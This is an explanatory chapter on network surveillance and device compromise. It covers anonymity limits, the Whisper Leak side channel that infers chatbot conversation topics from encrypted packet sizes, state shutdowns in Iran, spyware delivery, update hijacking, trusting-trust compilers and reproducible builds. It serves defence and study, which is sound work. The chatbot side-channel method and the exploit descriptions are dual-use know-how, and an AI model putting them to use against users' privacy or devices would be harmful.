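In 2018 Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved that a network can have at most two of three properties: strong anonymity, low delay and low bandwidth overhead. Strong anonymity means that an adversary who watches every link, and knows that one of two people sent a message, can guess which one at most negligibly better than chance.

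A simplified version of their argument shows where the limit comes from. Suppose there are N users. In each round, one of them sends a real message and a fraction β of them send dummies. The network must deliver every message within ℓ rounds. When Bob receives one, its sender must have sent something in the last ℓ rounds, so Mallory can rule out everyone who didn't. In that time at most ℓ(1 + βN) users can have sent anything, so to keep everyone under suspicion the network needs roughly

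ℓ(1 + βN) ≥ N.

With 1,000 users and no dummy messages, the system has to allow delays of up to 1,000 rounds, or about 17 minutes if a round lasts one second. With ten dummy messages per round, 91 rounds (about a minute and a half) are enough. If every user sends something in every round, one round (one second) is enough.

*On the Complexity of Anonymous Communication Through Public Networks* (2019) points out that the theorem holds even if the adversary only watches. If she also controls some of the relays, the requirements become stricter. Meeting them doesn't guarantee anonymity, since a badly designed network can use the required time and bandwidth and still leak. But the limit applies to near-perfect anonymity, and people who are content to hide among 50 others need much less time and bandwidth. *SoK on Performance Bounds in Anonymous Communication* (2020) compared the trilemma with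 three other published limits and found that the overhead depends heavily on what the network has to hide.

### What encrypted chatbot traffic gives away

Mallory may know that Alice uses a chatbot and want to know what she asks it. Chatbots generate answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. The usual encryption adds a fixed number of bytes to each piece of data, so packet sizes still reflect token lengths. This is a side channel, an unintended leak from which an observer can infer secrets.

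In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each to a chatbot 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the encrypted traffic from 28 models, trained classifiers on it, and tested them on phrasings left out of training. For many models the classifiers scored above 98%, where 100% would mean ranking every money-laundering conversation above every unrelated one.

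"Whisper Leak" projects that, for 17 of the 28 models it tested, a spy could catch between 5% and 20% of conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the study, cautions that these are projections from limited data. The test was also too small to show that false alarms are rare enough. For several models, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the spy tries to catch half the conversations, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary test questions would produce exactly this drop. A classifier that raises one false alarm per 10,000 conversations would probably raise none in a test of that size, yet if it caught 20% of the real cases, five out of six of its alarms would be wrong. A government might still find those alarms useful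 for deciding whom to watch more closely. McDonald and Bar Or also found that the attack improved with more training data, and they expect several conversations from one person to reveal more than a single conversation does.

OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and some never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the answer. When McDonald and Bar Or tested this on GPT-4o mini, run by Microsoft, the classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. That may be right for rare topics, where a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms. But Microsoft is judging its own fix, and McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that better attacks could change that conclusion.

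Sending tokens in batches of five or more protected most of the models tested but made answers stream less smoothly. Adding fake packets helped somewhat but doubled or tripled the traffic. Users can also choose a service that sends the whole answer at once, so Mallory learns little more than its total length and how long it took.

### The two generals

Mallory can also block messages, which causes trouble even if she blocks only some of them. Suppose Alice and Bob are generals camped on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. They win if they attack together, and whoever attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

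Alice sends "attack at dawn". She doesn't want to attack unless she knows that Bob received it, so Bob sends a confirmation. Now Bob doesn't want to attack unless he knows that his confirmation arrived, so Alice confirms that, and so on.

No number of confirmations can guarantee that Alice and Bob act alike. Suppose some plan could, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. Say its last message goes from Alice to Bob. Alice hears nothing afterwards, so she can't tell whether it arrived and must attack either way. Bob has to act as she does, so he must also attack either way. They could then drop the message and have a shorter plan, but the plan was already the shortest. The only remaining possibility is a plan with no messages, and then they can't agree on a time.

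Although the proof rules out certainty, Alice can still make it very likely that her order arrives if messengers are lost by chance. If each has an independent 50% chance of getting through and she sends 20 with the same order, all of them will fail only about once in a million times. This doesn't work against Mallory, who can stop all 20. Mallory can also let the order through and stop every reply. A signature would let Alice verify that a reply came from Bob, but only if she received it.

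Engineers usually design systems so that nobody needs to be certain a message arrived. A bank can put a unique number on each payment order, so a customer who gets no reply can resend the order without paying twice. The generals can't do this, because an attack can't be repeated safely.

### Blocking, delay and silence

Mallory can choose which messages to stop without reading them. She can block an app by its servers' addresses, cut off one person's phone, or drop packets of a certain size. She can also slow a connection until people give up on it, or delay a warning until it is too late to act on. If Alice includes the sending time in the encrypted message, Bob can tell that it was delayed, but only after it arrives.

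If Alice hears nothing from Bob, he may have nothing to say, his battery may be flat, the police may have arrested him, or Mallory may be dropping his messages. If they agree that Bob will send a signed message every hour, Alice will notice within an hour that something is wrong, but she won't know what. If she treats every missing message as an emergency, Mallory can cause one by dropping a single packet, but waiting to be sure gives Mallory more time.

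### Iran in 2026

Iran cut most of its roughly 90 million people off from the global internet twice in 2026. The first shutdown began on 8 January, during nationwide protests. The second began on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked the country, and lasted until 26 May. The main gateway to the outside world belongs to the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, so one organisation could stop nearly all the traffic.

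*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that local disruption had begun in late December, with phones showing a connection but apps not loading. By 4 January, web traffic that Cloudflare classed as human had fallen to about 35% of its earlier maximum, while the share from automated programs rose. Aceto and his colleagues suggest that unreliable connections discouraged people but had less effect on automated programs.

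During a shutdown in 2019, Iran withdrew many of the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that in 2026 Iran left 80–88% of its address blocks announced and silently discarded the packets. Anyone who monitored only the announcements would have missed the shutdown. The researchers probed every announced block from five cities, and in April 96.9% of the blocks did not answer. Like Alice, they could not tell what caused the silence, because a firewall may have blocked the probe or the address may have been unused. They therefore drew conclusions only from the overall rates and how these changed.

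Replies to scans could also be misleading. Between early April and mid-May, the number of Iranian machines that appeared to respond to an internet-wide scan rose from about 11,000 to 73,000. Equipment at the gateway forged most of the additional replies, which made it look as if the network was gradually recovering.

In January the authorities first cut the domestic network too, along with landlines and the privileged SIM cards normally exempt from restrictions, then restored access selectively. Filter Watch's *Iran Internet Shutdown Technical Analysis January 2026* (2026) lists government websites, approved news outlets, banks, shopping apps and some health and education services among the exceptions. After that shutdown, people could reach Gmail, GitHub and ChatGPT but not WhatsApp, which had generally worked before. Blocking an encrypted app can also compromise confidentiality if people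 switch to a domestic app whose messages the state can read.

In the second shutdown, most people could reach only sites on the domestic network, according to The National's *Iranians reach 120 days without internet as blackout continues* (2026). A small number had approved SIM cards or a service called Internet Pro. A pilot scheme in Tehran had already required applicants for international access to prove their identity in person, register a fixed address for their connection and promise in writing not to misuse it. Madory, in *Internet and Airstrikes*, describes a crackdown on people who shared their approved access with others. Scherling (2026), in *What Digital Isolation and Censorship Evasion Look Like In Wartime Iran*, reports that in March the authorities also blocked some holders of privileged SIM cards, but that text messages, probably from the government, still arrived warning people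 not to join crowds.

From abroad, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka could still see parts of the mobile carriers' core networks, the state backbone and the gateway. Some other "Iranian" networks that seemed to have survived were connected through foreign carriers, so their traffic had never passed through the gateway.

*Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on the day after the shutdown ended, connectivity was back to about 86% of its earlier level but traffic to only about 40%. Connectivity here means how many devices can connect, and traffic means how much data they exchange.

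A government that cuts off the internet for months, whether to stop protesters or a rogue AI system, has to make exceptions for the services it needs itself. It can cut off only what it controls. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports that Iran's deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said in September 2026 that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off the electricity instead.

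## How control of the network becomes control of the terminal

Mallory can read Alice's messages without breaking their encryption if she gets spyware onto Alice's phone, where it can copy messages before encryption or after decryption. Pegasus, which the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments, takes messages, photos, emails and calls from an infected phone and can secretly record its user, according to HotHardware's *NSO Zero-Click Malware Pwns Your iPhone With A Virtual CPU*.

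Mallory hasn't broken the encryption, but she no longer needs the traffic. Signal's ratchet doesn't keep her out, because spyware that stays on the phone can copy every new key as the phone makes it. A one-time pad doesn't help if Alice keeps it on the hacked phone or types her message there. And Alice can protect only her own end of the conversation, since Mallory can hack Bob's phone instead.

A phone loads web pages, receives messages and installs updates over the network, and attackers have used all three to take over terminals.

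### Rewriting a web page

In March 2023 Ahmed Eltantawy, a former Egyptian member of parliament, announced that he would run for president. That August and September, when he opened certain websites over his Vodafone Egypt mobile connection, a device in the network silently redirected his phone to a site that tried to install spyware called Predator. He had become suspicious and asked Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, to examine the phone. The group published its findings in *Predator in the Wires* (2023).

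The websites did not use HTTPS, the standard encryption for web traffic. Without it, a browser can't distinguish a real reply from a forged one. The device waited for a request to one of the chosen sites, suppressed the site's reply and sent its own, which redirected the browser to another page. That page showed harmless content and loaded the infection link in an invisible frame. The attack used three zero-days: one to run code in the browser, one to gain control of the operating system, and one to bypass the check that apps carry a valid signature. Apple fixed all three on 21 September 2023.

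The researchers also traced the device to a link between Telecom Egypt and Vodafone Egypt. Every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one. A router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet and reports its own address to the sender. The device copied the counter values it saw in real traffic, which made it harder to locate. The researchers therefore had their own server send it a packet whose counter had almost run out. The device copied the low value into its forged reply, which expired at the next router, and that router reported its address to the researchers.

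Citizen Lab couldn't tell from the measurement which company's side the device was on. It suspects Vodafone's, because picking out one subscriber requires access to the customer database. It attributes the attack to the Egyptian government with high confidence, because Egypt was a known Predator customer and the device was inside the country. It also identified the device as a Sandvine PacketLogic, a commercial traffic-management product, because it behaved exactly like one that Turkey's main carrier uses to block websites.

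HTTPS would have stopped this attack, since Mallory would have needed a false certificate for each site. But a single visit to an unencrypted page is enough for the attack to work, and HTTPS doesn't help against malicious links, because a malicious site can have a valid certificate for its own name. In September 2021 Eltantawy received a text message disguised as a security warning from WhatsApp, and Predator was on his phone about two and a half minutes after he read it.

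### Messages that nobody has to open

A zero-click attack doesn't require the phone's owner to tap anything, so avoiding links from strangers doesn't prevent it. The phone has to process a message before displaying it. It unpacks the attachment, identifies the file type and prepares a preview. If the code that does this has a flaw, a specially made file can take over the phone before the owner has seen anything.

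Citizen Lab's *FORCEDENTRY NSO Group iMessage Zero-Click Exploit Captured in the Wild* (2021) describes an attack of this kind on a Saudi activist. The malicious files arrived through Apple's iMessage with names ending in ".gif", the usual ending for short animations. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, explained how the files worked. iMessage passed every file with that ending to a general image library, which identified the format from the file's contents instead of its name. This exposed the code for more than 20 image formats to anyone who knew the activist's phone number. NSO used a flaw in the code for one of them, a late-1990s format for compressing scanned documents. Apple had recently built a protected compartment for handling incoming messages, but the image library processed these files outside it.

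Mallory only needs the network to deliver her message, so this kind of attack works just as well over a network that nobody has compromised. End-to-end encryption helps her, because Apple's servers can't inspect an attachment they can't decrypt.

In 2021, Beer and Groß called a zero-click exploit "a weapon against which there is no defense", other than not using a device. The following year Apple introduced Lockdown Mode, which switches off most types of message attachment and other features that attackers have exploited. In 2023 another NSO zero-click attack could infect iPhones running the latest version of iOS (Beer, 2025, *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*). Citizen Lab's *BLASTPASS* (2023) advised people at high risk to turn on Lockdown Mode, which Citizen Lab believed would block the attack. The Independent reported that Citizen Lab also thought the 2023 attempt on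 Eltantawy probably failed because his phone was in Lockdown Mode.

These are informed judgements about two attacks, and nobody can test Lockdown Mode against exploits that are still secret. But the principle is sound, because code that doesn't run can't be exploited, and each feature Alice gives up leaves Mallory less code to search for flaws.

### Four ways to subvert an update

An update can replace almost any software on a machine, so anyone who can get the machine to accept a forged update controls it. Makers therefore sign their updates. The maker computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key, and the device checks the signature with a public key it already holds. If Mallory changes the file, the hash changes and the signature check fails.

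A signature check can still leave gaps. *When Textbook RSA is Used to Protect the Privacy of Hundreds* (2018) sets out how the Windows version of QQ Browser, made by the Chinese company Tencent, updated itself:

1. The browser asked the server, without encryption, whether there was a new version.
2. The server replied, also without encryption, with a download address and the file's hash.
3. The browser downloaded the file and compared its hash with the one in the reply.
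4. It checked that Tencent had signed the file, and ran it.

Step 3 doesn't protect against Mallory, who can replace both the file and the hash. Step 4 stops her from running her own program. But the procedure doesn't check that the file is newer than the installed version, or even that it is a browser. Mallory could send an old version that has a known flaw but is still genuinely signed by Tencent. She could also reply that there is no update, and the browser would keep whatever flaws it has.

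Attackers exploited a weaker check in Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers. From June 2025 they had access to a server at the company that hosted its website, and they redirected selected users' update requests to their own servers. The updater didn't properly verify what it downloaded, so it ran the malicious files. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) carries the developer's account, in which several researchers judge the attackers to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers lost access to the server on 2 September, when the hosting company installed routine updates, but they kept login details for internal services and may have been able to redirect traffic until 2 December.

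Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) counted about a dozen targeted machines, belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government organisation in the Philippines, a financial organisation in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. Kaspersky sees only machines that run its products, so there were probably more. Almost everyone else who updated Notepad++ during the attack received the real program, which helps explain why the attack went unnoticed for so long. The attackers also changed their methods about once a month.

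Windows checked software signatures, but the makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, got around the check. Microsoft ran a licensing service that issued certificates to business customers, and Windows accepted software signed with them as Microsoft's own. These certificates weren't enough on newer versions of Windows, so the attackers also used a collision in MD5, an old hash function. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash, and researchers had published MD5 collisions in 2004. Since a signature covers only the hash, a signature on one file also fits the other. The attackers got Microsoft's service to sign a harmless certificate, then transferred the signature to one that could sign software.

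Flame's makers also needed control of part of the network. According to Microsoft (2012), an attacker could imitate Windows Update only by combining an unauthorized certificate with a man-in-the-middle attack.

SolarWinds made Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service had broken into the company as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. According to BTW Media's *SolarWinds Orion and the build system compromise*, the intruders added hostile code to Orion before SolarWinds signed it, and the company shipped the result through its normal release process with a valid signature. Even customers who checked everything they could would have installed it.

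Nearly 18,000 customers received the update. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the attackers then targeted a smaller group of valuable customers. Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents* reports that SolarWinds put that group at fewer than 100 and that a National Security Council official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The security company FireEye noticed an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, nearly two years after the first break-in at SolarWinds.

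### What signers and logs can fix

A properly checked signature would have stopped the Notepad++ attackers, who controlled the path to the users but had no signing key that a strict updater would accept. In December 2025 the developer changed the updater to verify the signature and certificate of every download. The server now signs its replies as well.

Signing two more pieces of information closes the gaps in the QQ Browser procedure. If the signed data includes a version number, the device can reject anything older than what it has. If it includes an expiry date, Mallory can't keep replaying an old "no update" reply, because the device will reject it after that date. The Update Framework, an open design that several large software projects use, includes both.

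The maker's key is still a single point of failure. An updater can instead require signatures from two out of three people who keep their keys separately. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. With one signer, Mallory can forge updates with probability 1%. With two out of three, and independent thefts, the probability is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,400. Requiring all three would make it one in a million, but then a single lost key would stop all updates.

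Extra signers would not have helped SolarWinds if they had signed whatever the build server produced. Each signer has to build the program separately from its source code and sign only if the results match bit for bit. This exposes hostile code inserted during the build, but not hostile code in the source itself. It also misses code added by a compromised compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, if all the signers use the same one.

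The last defence is a public log of released software, similar to the logs of certificates and keys. The maker records the hash of every release, and the updater refuses any file whose hash isn't in the log. Google keeps such a log for the system software of its Pixel phones. To give Alice a special version, a thief with the signing key or a government with a court order would have to get that version's hash into the public log, where researchers can ask what it is for.

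A software log only helps if someone examines the entries, and an entry doesn't show whether the software is safe. SolarWinds itself would have logged the compromised Orion update, believing it to be an ordinary release. Like a key log, a software log also needs an independent auditor in case Mallory shows Alice a false copy.

### Whether to install the update

If these cases led Alice to stop installing updates, her phone would keep every flaw that its maker has since fixed. Attackers can find those flaws by comparing the old code with the new. The Salt Typhoon hackers relied on flaws that had already been fixed in newer versions. The people who hijacked Notepad++'s updates lost access to the server they were using because the hosting company installed an update.

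Microsoft faced this problem with Flame, when its customers had just learned that attackers could imitate Windows Update. *Security Advisory 2718704 collision attack details WU update rollout* (Reavey, 2012) still urged everyone who wasn't installing updates automatically to start immediately. Microsoft first invalidated every certificate that the licensing service had issued, then strengthened Windows Update, and published the details of the attack only after most customers had the first fix. Customers had to rely on Windows Update to get its own repair. Microsoft's advice was still right for nearly all of them, because few faced an adversary who held a forged certificate and controlled their connection, whereas anyone on the internet could exploit a known flaw.

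Waiting a week before installing an update is a common compromise. It protects Alice from a bad update that other people catch within the week, but it wouldn't have protected a SolarWinds customer, and it leaves the flaw that the update fixes open for longer. Someone who fears being singled out would do better to compare the file's hash with that of the copy a person on another network received. This would have exposed the Notepad++ attack but not the SolarWinds one, because SolarWinds' customers all received the same hostile file.

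### Twenty phones

In a group chat every phone holds every message, so Mallory needs only one of them. Suppose 20 people take part and each phone has a 2% chance of carrying spyware, independently of the others. All 20 phones are clean with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, so the probability that Mallory can read the chat is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

If each member's phone has an independent 2% risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one phone in a group of 100 is compromised is 87%. To bring that chance down to 5% in a group of 20, every member would have to cut the risk on their own phone to about 0.26%, which would be hard for the least careful member. Cutting the group to five brings the chance to just under 10% without anyone having to secure their phone better.

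The calculation assumes that phones fail independently, but they often fail together because millions of them run the same code. NSO used a single flaw in WhatsApp's calling function against more than 1,400 phones in two weeks, according to Citizen Lab. FORCEDENTRY worked on iPhones, Macs and Apple Watches, so moving secrets from an iPhone to a Mac gave no protection against it. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, warn of the same effect on a larger scale in AI systems, which depend on model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels that many organisations share. They write that a compromise there creates "common-mode risk across otherwise independent organizations".

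Shared software can make Mallory less likely to read the group chat, but it lets a single attack compromise more phones. In the extreme case, all 20 people own the same model of phone, and there is a 2% chance that Mallory has a working attack on it. She then has a 2% chance of reading the chat, but if she succeeds, she gets all 20 phones. If the members used 20 different models, each with the same 2% risk, she would have 20 separate chances to get in, and her chance of reading the chat would be 33%.

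Using different devices helps when an attacker must hack several people at once. If the three people who sign updates all use the same model of laptop, and one flaw with a 1% chance of being exploited gives Mallory all their keys, she can forge updates with probability 1%, the same as if there were only one signer. The signers should therefore use different hardware and operating systems, even though a group chat gains nothing from such variety.

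In reality, Mallory will start with whoever has the oldest phone or taps the most links, rather than picking phones at random. How far she gets depends mostly on how much she is willing to spend.

### Cheaper flaws

A chain of zero-days that can take over a phone can reportedly sell for millions of dollars. Each use risks that investment, because once researchers capture a copy, the phone's maker fixes the flaws. Attackers have therefore had good reason to save these chains for valuable targets, such as a presidential candidate, and most people's phones have been safe partly because attacking them wasn't worth the price.

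AI may make such attacks easier. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how in spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in essential software that had long been in use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find similar flaws and use them in attacks. CSIS adds that Mythos was "reportedly" able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours. That would be the most alarming result, but CSIS relays it second-hand, and it is hard to assess without knowing which systems these were and what access the model started with.

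The companies at first gave these models only to the US government and trusted firms, so that defenders could begin fixing flaws before attackers had similar tools. That head start may be short. CSIS writes that, by most assessments, China either has such models already or will have them in slightly less than a year. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models have historically trailed the best American ones by six months to a year, and notes that the newest Chinese models are already competitive on some tasks. The Chinese models he compares are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the maker's restrictions. Attackers also seem to be using AI already. Axios mentions an attack on US water systems that used what appeared to be an AI-generated script.

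### Whether defenders can patch faster

Developers can use the same models to find flaws and fix them. They also have advantages over attackers, since they have the source code and can search it before they release the program.

A simple model shows why giving both attackers and defenders better tools for finding flaws could make a program either less or more secure. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each find the same share of them independently, and defenders fix everything they find. If each side finds 10%, the attackers know 10 flaws and the defenders have fixed one of those, which leaves 9 to exploit. If each side finds 50%, 25 are left, and if each finds 99%, only about one is left. In general, when each side finds a share *a*, attackers can exploit a share *a*(1 − *a*), which rises until *a* reaches one half and then falls toward zero.

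The model leaves out several things. If both sides run the same AI system, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever runs it first and makes the defenders' head start more valuable. But programs gain new flaws with each release. CSIS cites experts who warn that more than 10% of the code AI systems write introduces new vulnerabilities, and AI writes a growing share of all code.

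The FORCEDENTRY case suggests that a capable company can fix a flaw quickly once it knows about it. NSO had been using FORCEDENTRY since at least February 2021. Citizen Lab had a backup of the activist's phone from March but recognised the files only when it looked again months later. It sent them to Apple on 7 September, and Apple released a fix six days later, on 13 September. The flaw had stayed open for more than six months because nobody outside NSO had found it. If AI can shorten the search for such flaws, companies like Apple stand to gain a great deal.

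Smaller projects are slower to release fixes. The stricter Notepad++ updater came out about six months after the hijacking began, and in February 2026 the version that would fully enforce its checks was still about a month away. CSIS finds that AI has sped up monitoring and some kinds of repair, but mostly in pilots and controlled settings. CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before such defences are widely used, and is most concerned about volunteer-run software, small businesses, and water and power companies with old control equipment.

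A fix also has to be installed before it protects a computer. If the owner never installs updates, the flaws that defenders discover stay open on that computer, and the number of flaws that attackers can use in the example rises from 10 to 50 to 99.

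## Whether a clean machine can be had, and what removing storage achieves

Suppose Alice thinks her laptop is compromised. She can wipe it and reinstall everything, but the new software will reach her over Mallory's network, and she will check its signatures on a machine she no longer trusts. Another laptop would come with software that somebody else installed. She could use only programs whose source code is public, read the code and build the programs herself, but she would need a compiler to turn the code into a program, and somebody else built the compiler.

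### A compiler that infects itself

Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how to hide a back door that can't be found by reading source code. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to build the new one, so the new compiler can contain something that its source code no longer shows.

His harmless example was the vertical tab, a special character with the code number 11. To make the compiler accept a new abbreviation for it, he wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source once and built a new compiler. He could then replace the 11 in the source with the abbreviation, because the new compiler already translated it correctly. Every later version still produced 11, although the number no longer appeared in the source.

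The attack uses the same trick:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew.
2. He added another change, so that whenever it compiled a compiler, it inserted both changes.
3. He built this compiler and installed it as the official one.
4. He deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean. But the installed compiler put both changes into every new compiler built with it, and each new compiler put the extra password into the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

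Thompson also tried the attack on real users, according to David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, though he never released the compiler outside his own organisation. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The users noticed and played with the compiler until the attack stopped copying itself, and Thompson isn't sure they ever realised what it was.

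Known criminal attacks have been cruder. In 2015 someone persuaded app developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, and the security company FireEye estimated that this put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. The tampered copy didn't reproduce itself, so developers could remove it by installing the real Xcode. The only case Wheeler gives of a self-copying compiler planted with bad intent is one programmer's recollection of sabotage by a former graduate student. But a successful attack of this kind would leave little evidence, so the lack of known cases is only a weak sign that such attacks are rare.

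### Compiling twice

Wheeler's 2009 dissertation develops a test for Thompson's attack from an idea that the programmer Henry Spencer had sketched in a few sentences. Suppose Alice has a suspect compiler, S, and its published source code. She also needs a second compiler, T, that can compile this source and doesn't descend from S.

1. Alice compiles S's source with S and checks that she gets an exact copy of S. An infected compiler would pass this check too, but it shows that the build is repeatable.
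2. She compiles S's source with T. Call the result X.
3. She compiles S's source again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
4. She compares Y with S, bit by bit.

X and S will almost certainly be different files, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way. But if S hasn't been tampered with, both are translations of the same source, so they should do the same thing. A program that adds 2 and 2 prints 4 whichever compiler built it. X and S should likewise produce identical files when they compile the same source. When each compiles the source they were built from, X produces Y and S produces S, so Y and S should match. If S carries Thompson's changes, Y won't contain them and the two files will differ.

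A match proves that S corresponds to its source code. Alice still has to read the source, since a back door written openly in it would pass the test. A mismatch proves only that one of the assumptions is false, and the cause may be an attack, a bug, or a date that the compiler writes into each file.

The main assumption is that T doesn't insert the same changes as S. T can be slow, old or even malicious in other ways, as long as it compiles this source correctly. Alice can also choose T after Mallory has done her work, and repeat the test with several other compilers. To escape detection, Mallory would have to have infected all of them in advance, so Alice needs only one compiler that Mallory didn't infect.

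Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had infected on purpose. Other programmers have since used it on the compiler in GNU Mes, a minimal tool for building a system from scratch, and got identical results on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because all three systems used GCC to do the compiling.

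### An infected tool that compiles nothing

A Linux distribution is a complete operating system made up of thousands of separate packages. Its developers build it from a seed, a small set of ready-made programs that includes a compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, tampered with the seed of a distribution called NixOS. They changed only "strip", a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs, and left the compiler alone.

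Their version infected each new copy of strip, even though the source code was clean. It also added a harmless message to the other programs it handled. The researchers then built a full graphical installer and ran 3,791 of its programs. All of them printed the message except Firefox, whose build instructions skip strip. Every package still built, and all the functional tests passed.

Wheeler's test would miss this attack if Alice used the infected strip throughout, because strip would alter both of the files she compares. His proof still holds, since it assumes that every tool used in the test is clean. But people who apply the test tend to vary the compiler and forget the other tools.

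The attack has so far worked only in a laboratory. A real attacker would first have to get a tampered program into the seed, and other distributions may not use strip in the same way. But Malka and colleagues deliberately made their version easy to detect, and they note that an attacker's version could infect only new copies of strip for years, until it reached the right target.

### Rebuilding what someone else built

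Few people will compile their own operating system, but the rest can benefit from those who do. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets exactly the same file. Strangers can then check a maker's file for the kind of tampering that SolarWinds suffered. The usual obstacle is that many programs record when they were built, or in which folder, so the file comes out slightly different each time.

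Debian, a large volunteer-run Linux distribution, is the most ambitious example. Levsen reports that in May 2026 independent rebuilding reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PCs in Debian's next release, 95.6% in its current release, and 82.7% in the current release's security updates. Only 15 source packages accounted for the failures among the updates. Reproducible Builds, the project behind this work, reports a figure of 95.4% for the next release from separate tests that vary the build conditions to find causes of mismatches.

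That month Debian's release managers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Their software now holds back new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that are no longer reproducible. Gevers (2026), a member of the team, wrote in a follow-up that there would be exceptions.

On Levsen's example system, 60 of 2,268 packages weren't reproducible, and Mallory needs to tamper with only one of them. The rebuilders also have to be independent of each other. Debian has five or six rebuilding services, and Levsen, who works on the official one, asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him.

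Phones are further behind. Two-thirds of the Android apps in the IzzyOnDroid collection had reproducible builds in June 2026, according to Reproducible Builds (2026). In October 2025, Reproducible Builds reported that Google's Play Store was breaking reproducible builds for Signal.

Old software also becomes harder to check. Reproducible Builds describes a study of 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, another Android app collection, had once confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, or about 78% of the total. Most failures happened because a component the build needed was no longer available.

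### Starting from 357 bytes

If everyone builds from the same infected seed, they all get the same infected files, so reproducible builds don't expose the infection. The remedy is to shrink the seed until a person can check it.

In 2018 the seed of Guix, another Linux distribution, was about 250 MB, which its developers considered next to impossible to inspect (*Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap*, 2018). By 2023 they had reduced it to a 357-byte program, from which they build a system of more than 22,000 packages. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* calls this a first in the history of Unix, as far as the developers know.

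The 357-byte program, called hex0, reads pairs of typed digits and letters and turns each pair into one byte. In this notation, hex0 itself is 714 characters long, and a patient person can check every character against the commented listing. According to Guix, hex0 builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and so on up to a simple compiler, then GNU Mes, and finally the standard tools.

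This approach removes most places where a self-copying attack could hide. But the 357 bytes still need a processor to run on and, in practice, an operating system kernel. Somebody also has to read the source code of everything built on top. With enough work, Alice can trace her software back to text that people can read, but the machine she runs it on already contains other software.

### What is left when the disk is gone

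Alice could take the disk out of her computer and start it from a DVD, which Mallory can't rewrite, or from an image that another machine sends over the network. The operating system then runs entirely in memory. Mallory could still keep malware on the computer, because it has many small stores of data besides its disk.

| Component | What it keeps without power | What a compromised one could do |
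|---|---|---|
| Motherboard | The firmware that starts the machine | Alter the operating system as it loads |
| Network card | Its own firmware | Copy or change traffic, and perhaps read main memory |
| Graphics card | Its own firmware | Perhaps read main memory |
| Management controller, in servers | A small, separate operating system | Restart the server, watch its screen, supply a false startup disc |
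| Keyboard, webcam, docking station | Often some firmware | Record what Alice types, or type commands itself |

The cards are a risk to main memory because, to save time, computers let them read and write it without involving the processor. Newer machines can limit which parts of memory each card may reach, but only if the firmware and operating system switch the limits on correctly.

Ordinary malware stays on a computer by saving itself to the disk, so if Alice removes the disk, the malware disappears when she switches off the power. If she works for eight hours and then restarts, malware that arrives at a random moment lasts four hours on average, when it might otherwise have lasted years. Mallory then has to break in again, and each new attempt gives someone a chance to capture her method. A thief who steals the machine while it is off also finds no old messages or keys on it.

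Tails, a Linux system for people at high risk of surveillance, works much like this. It starts from a USB stick and by default keeps no data after shutdown. Anyone can also rebuild its image to check the published one.

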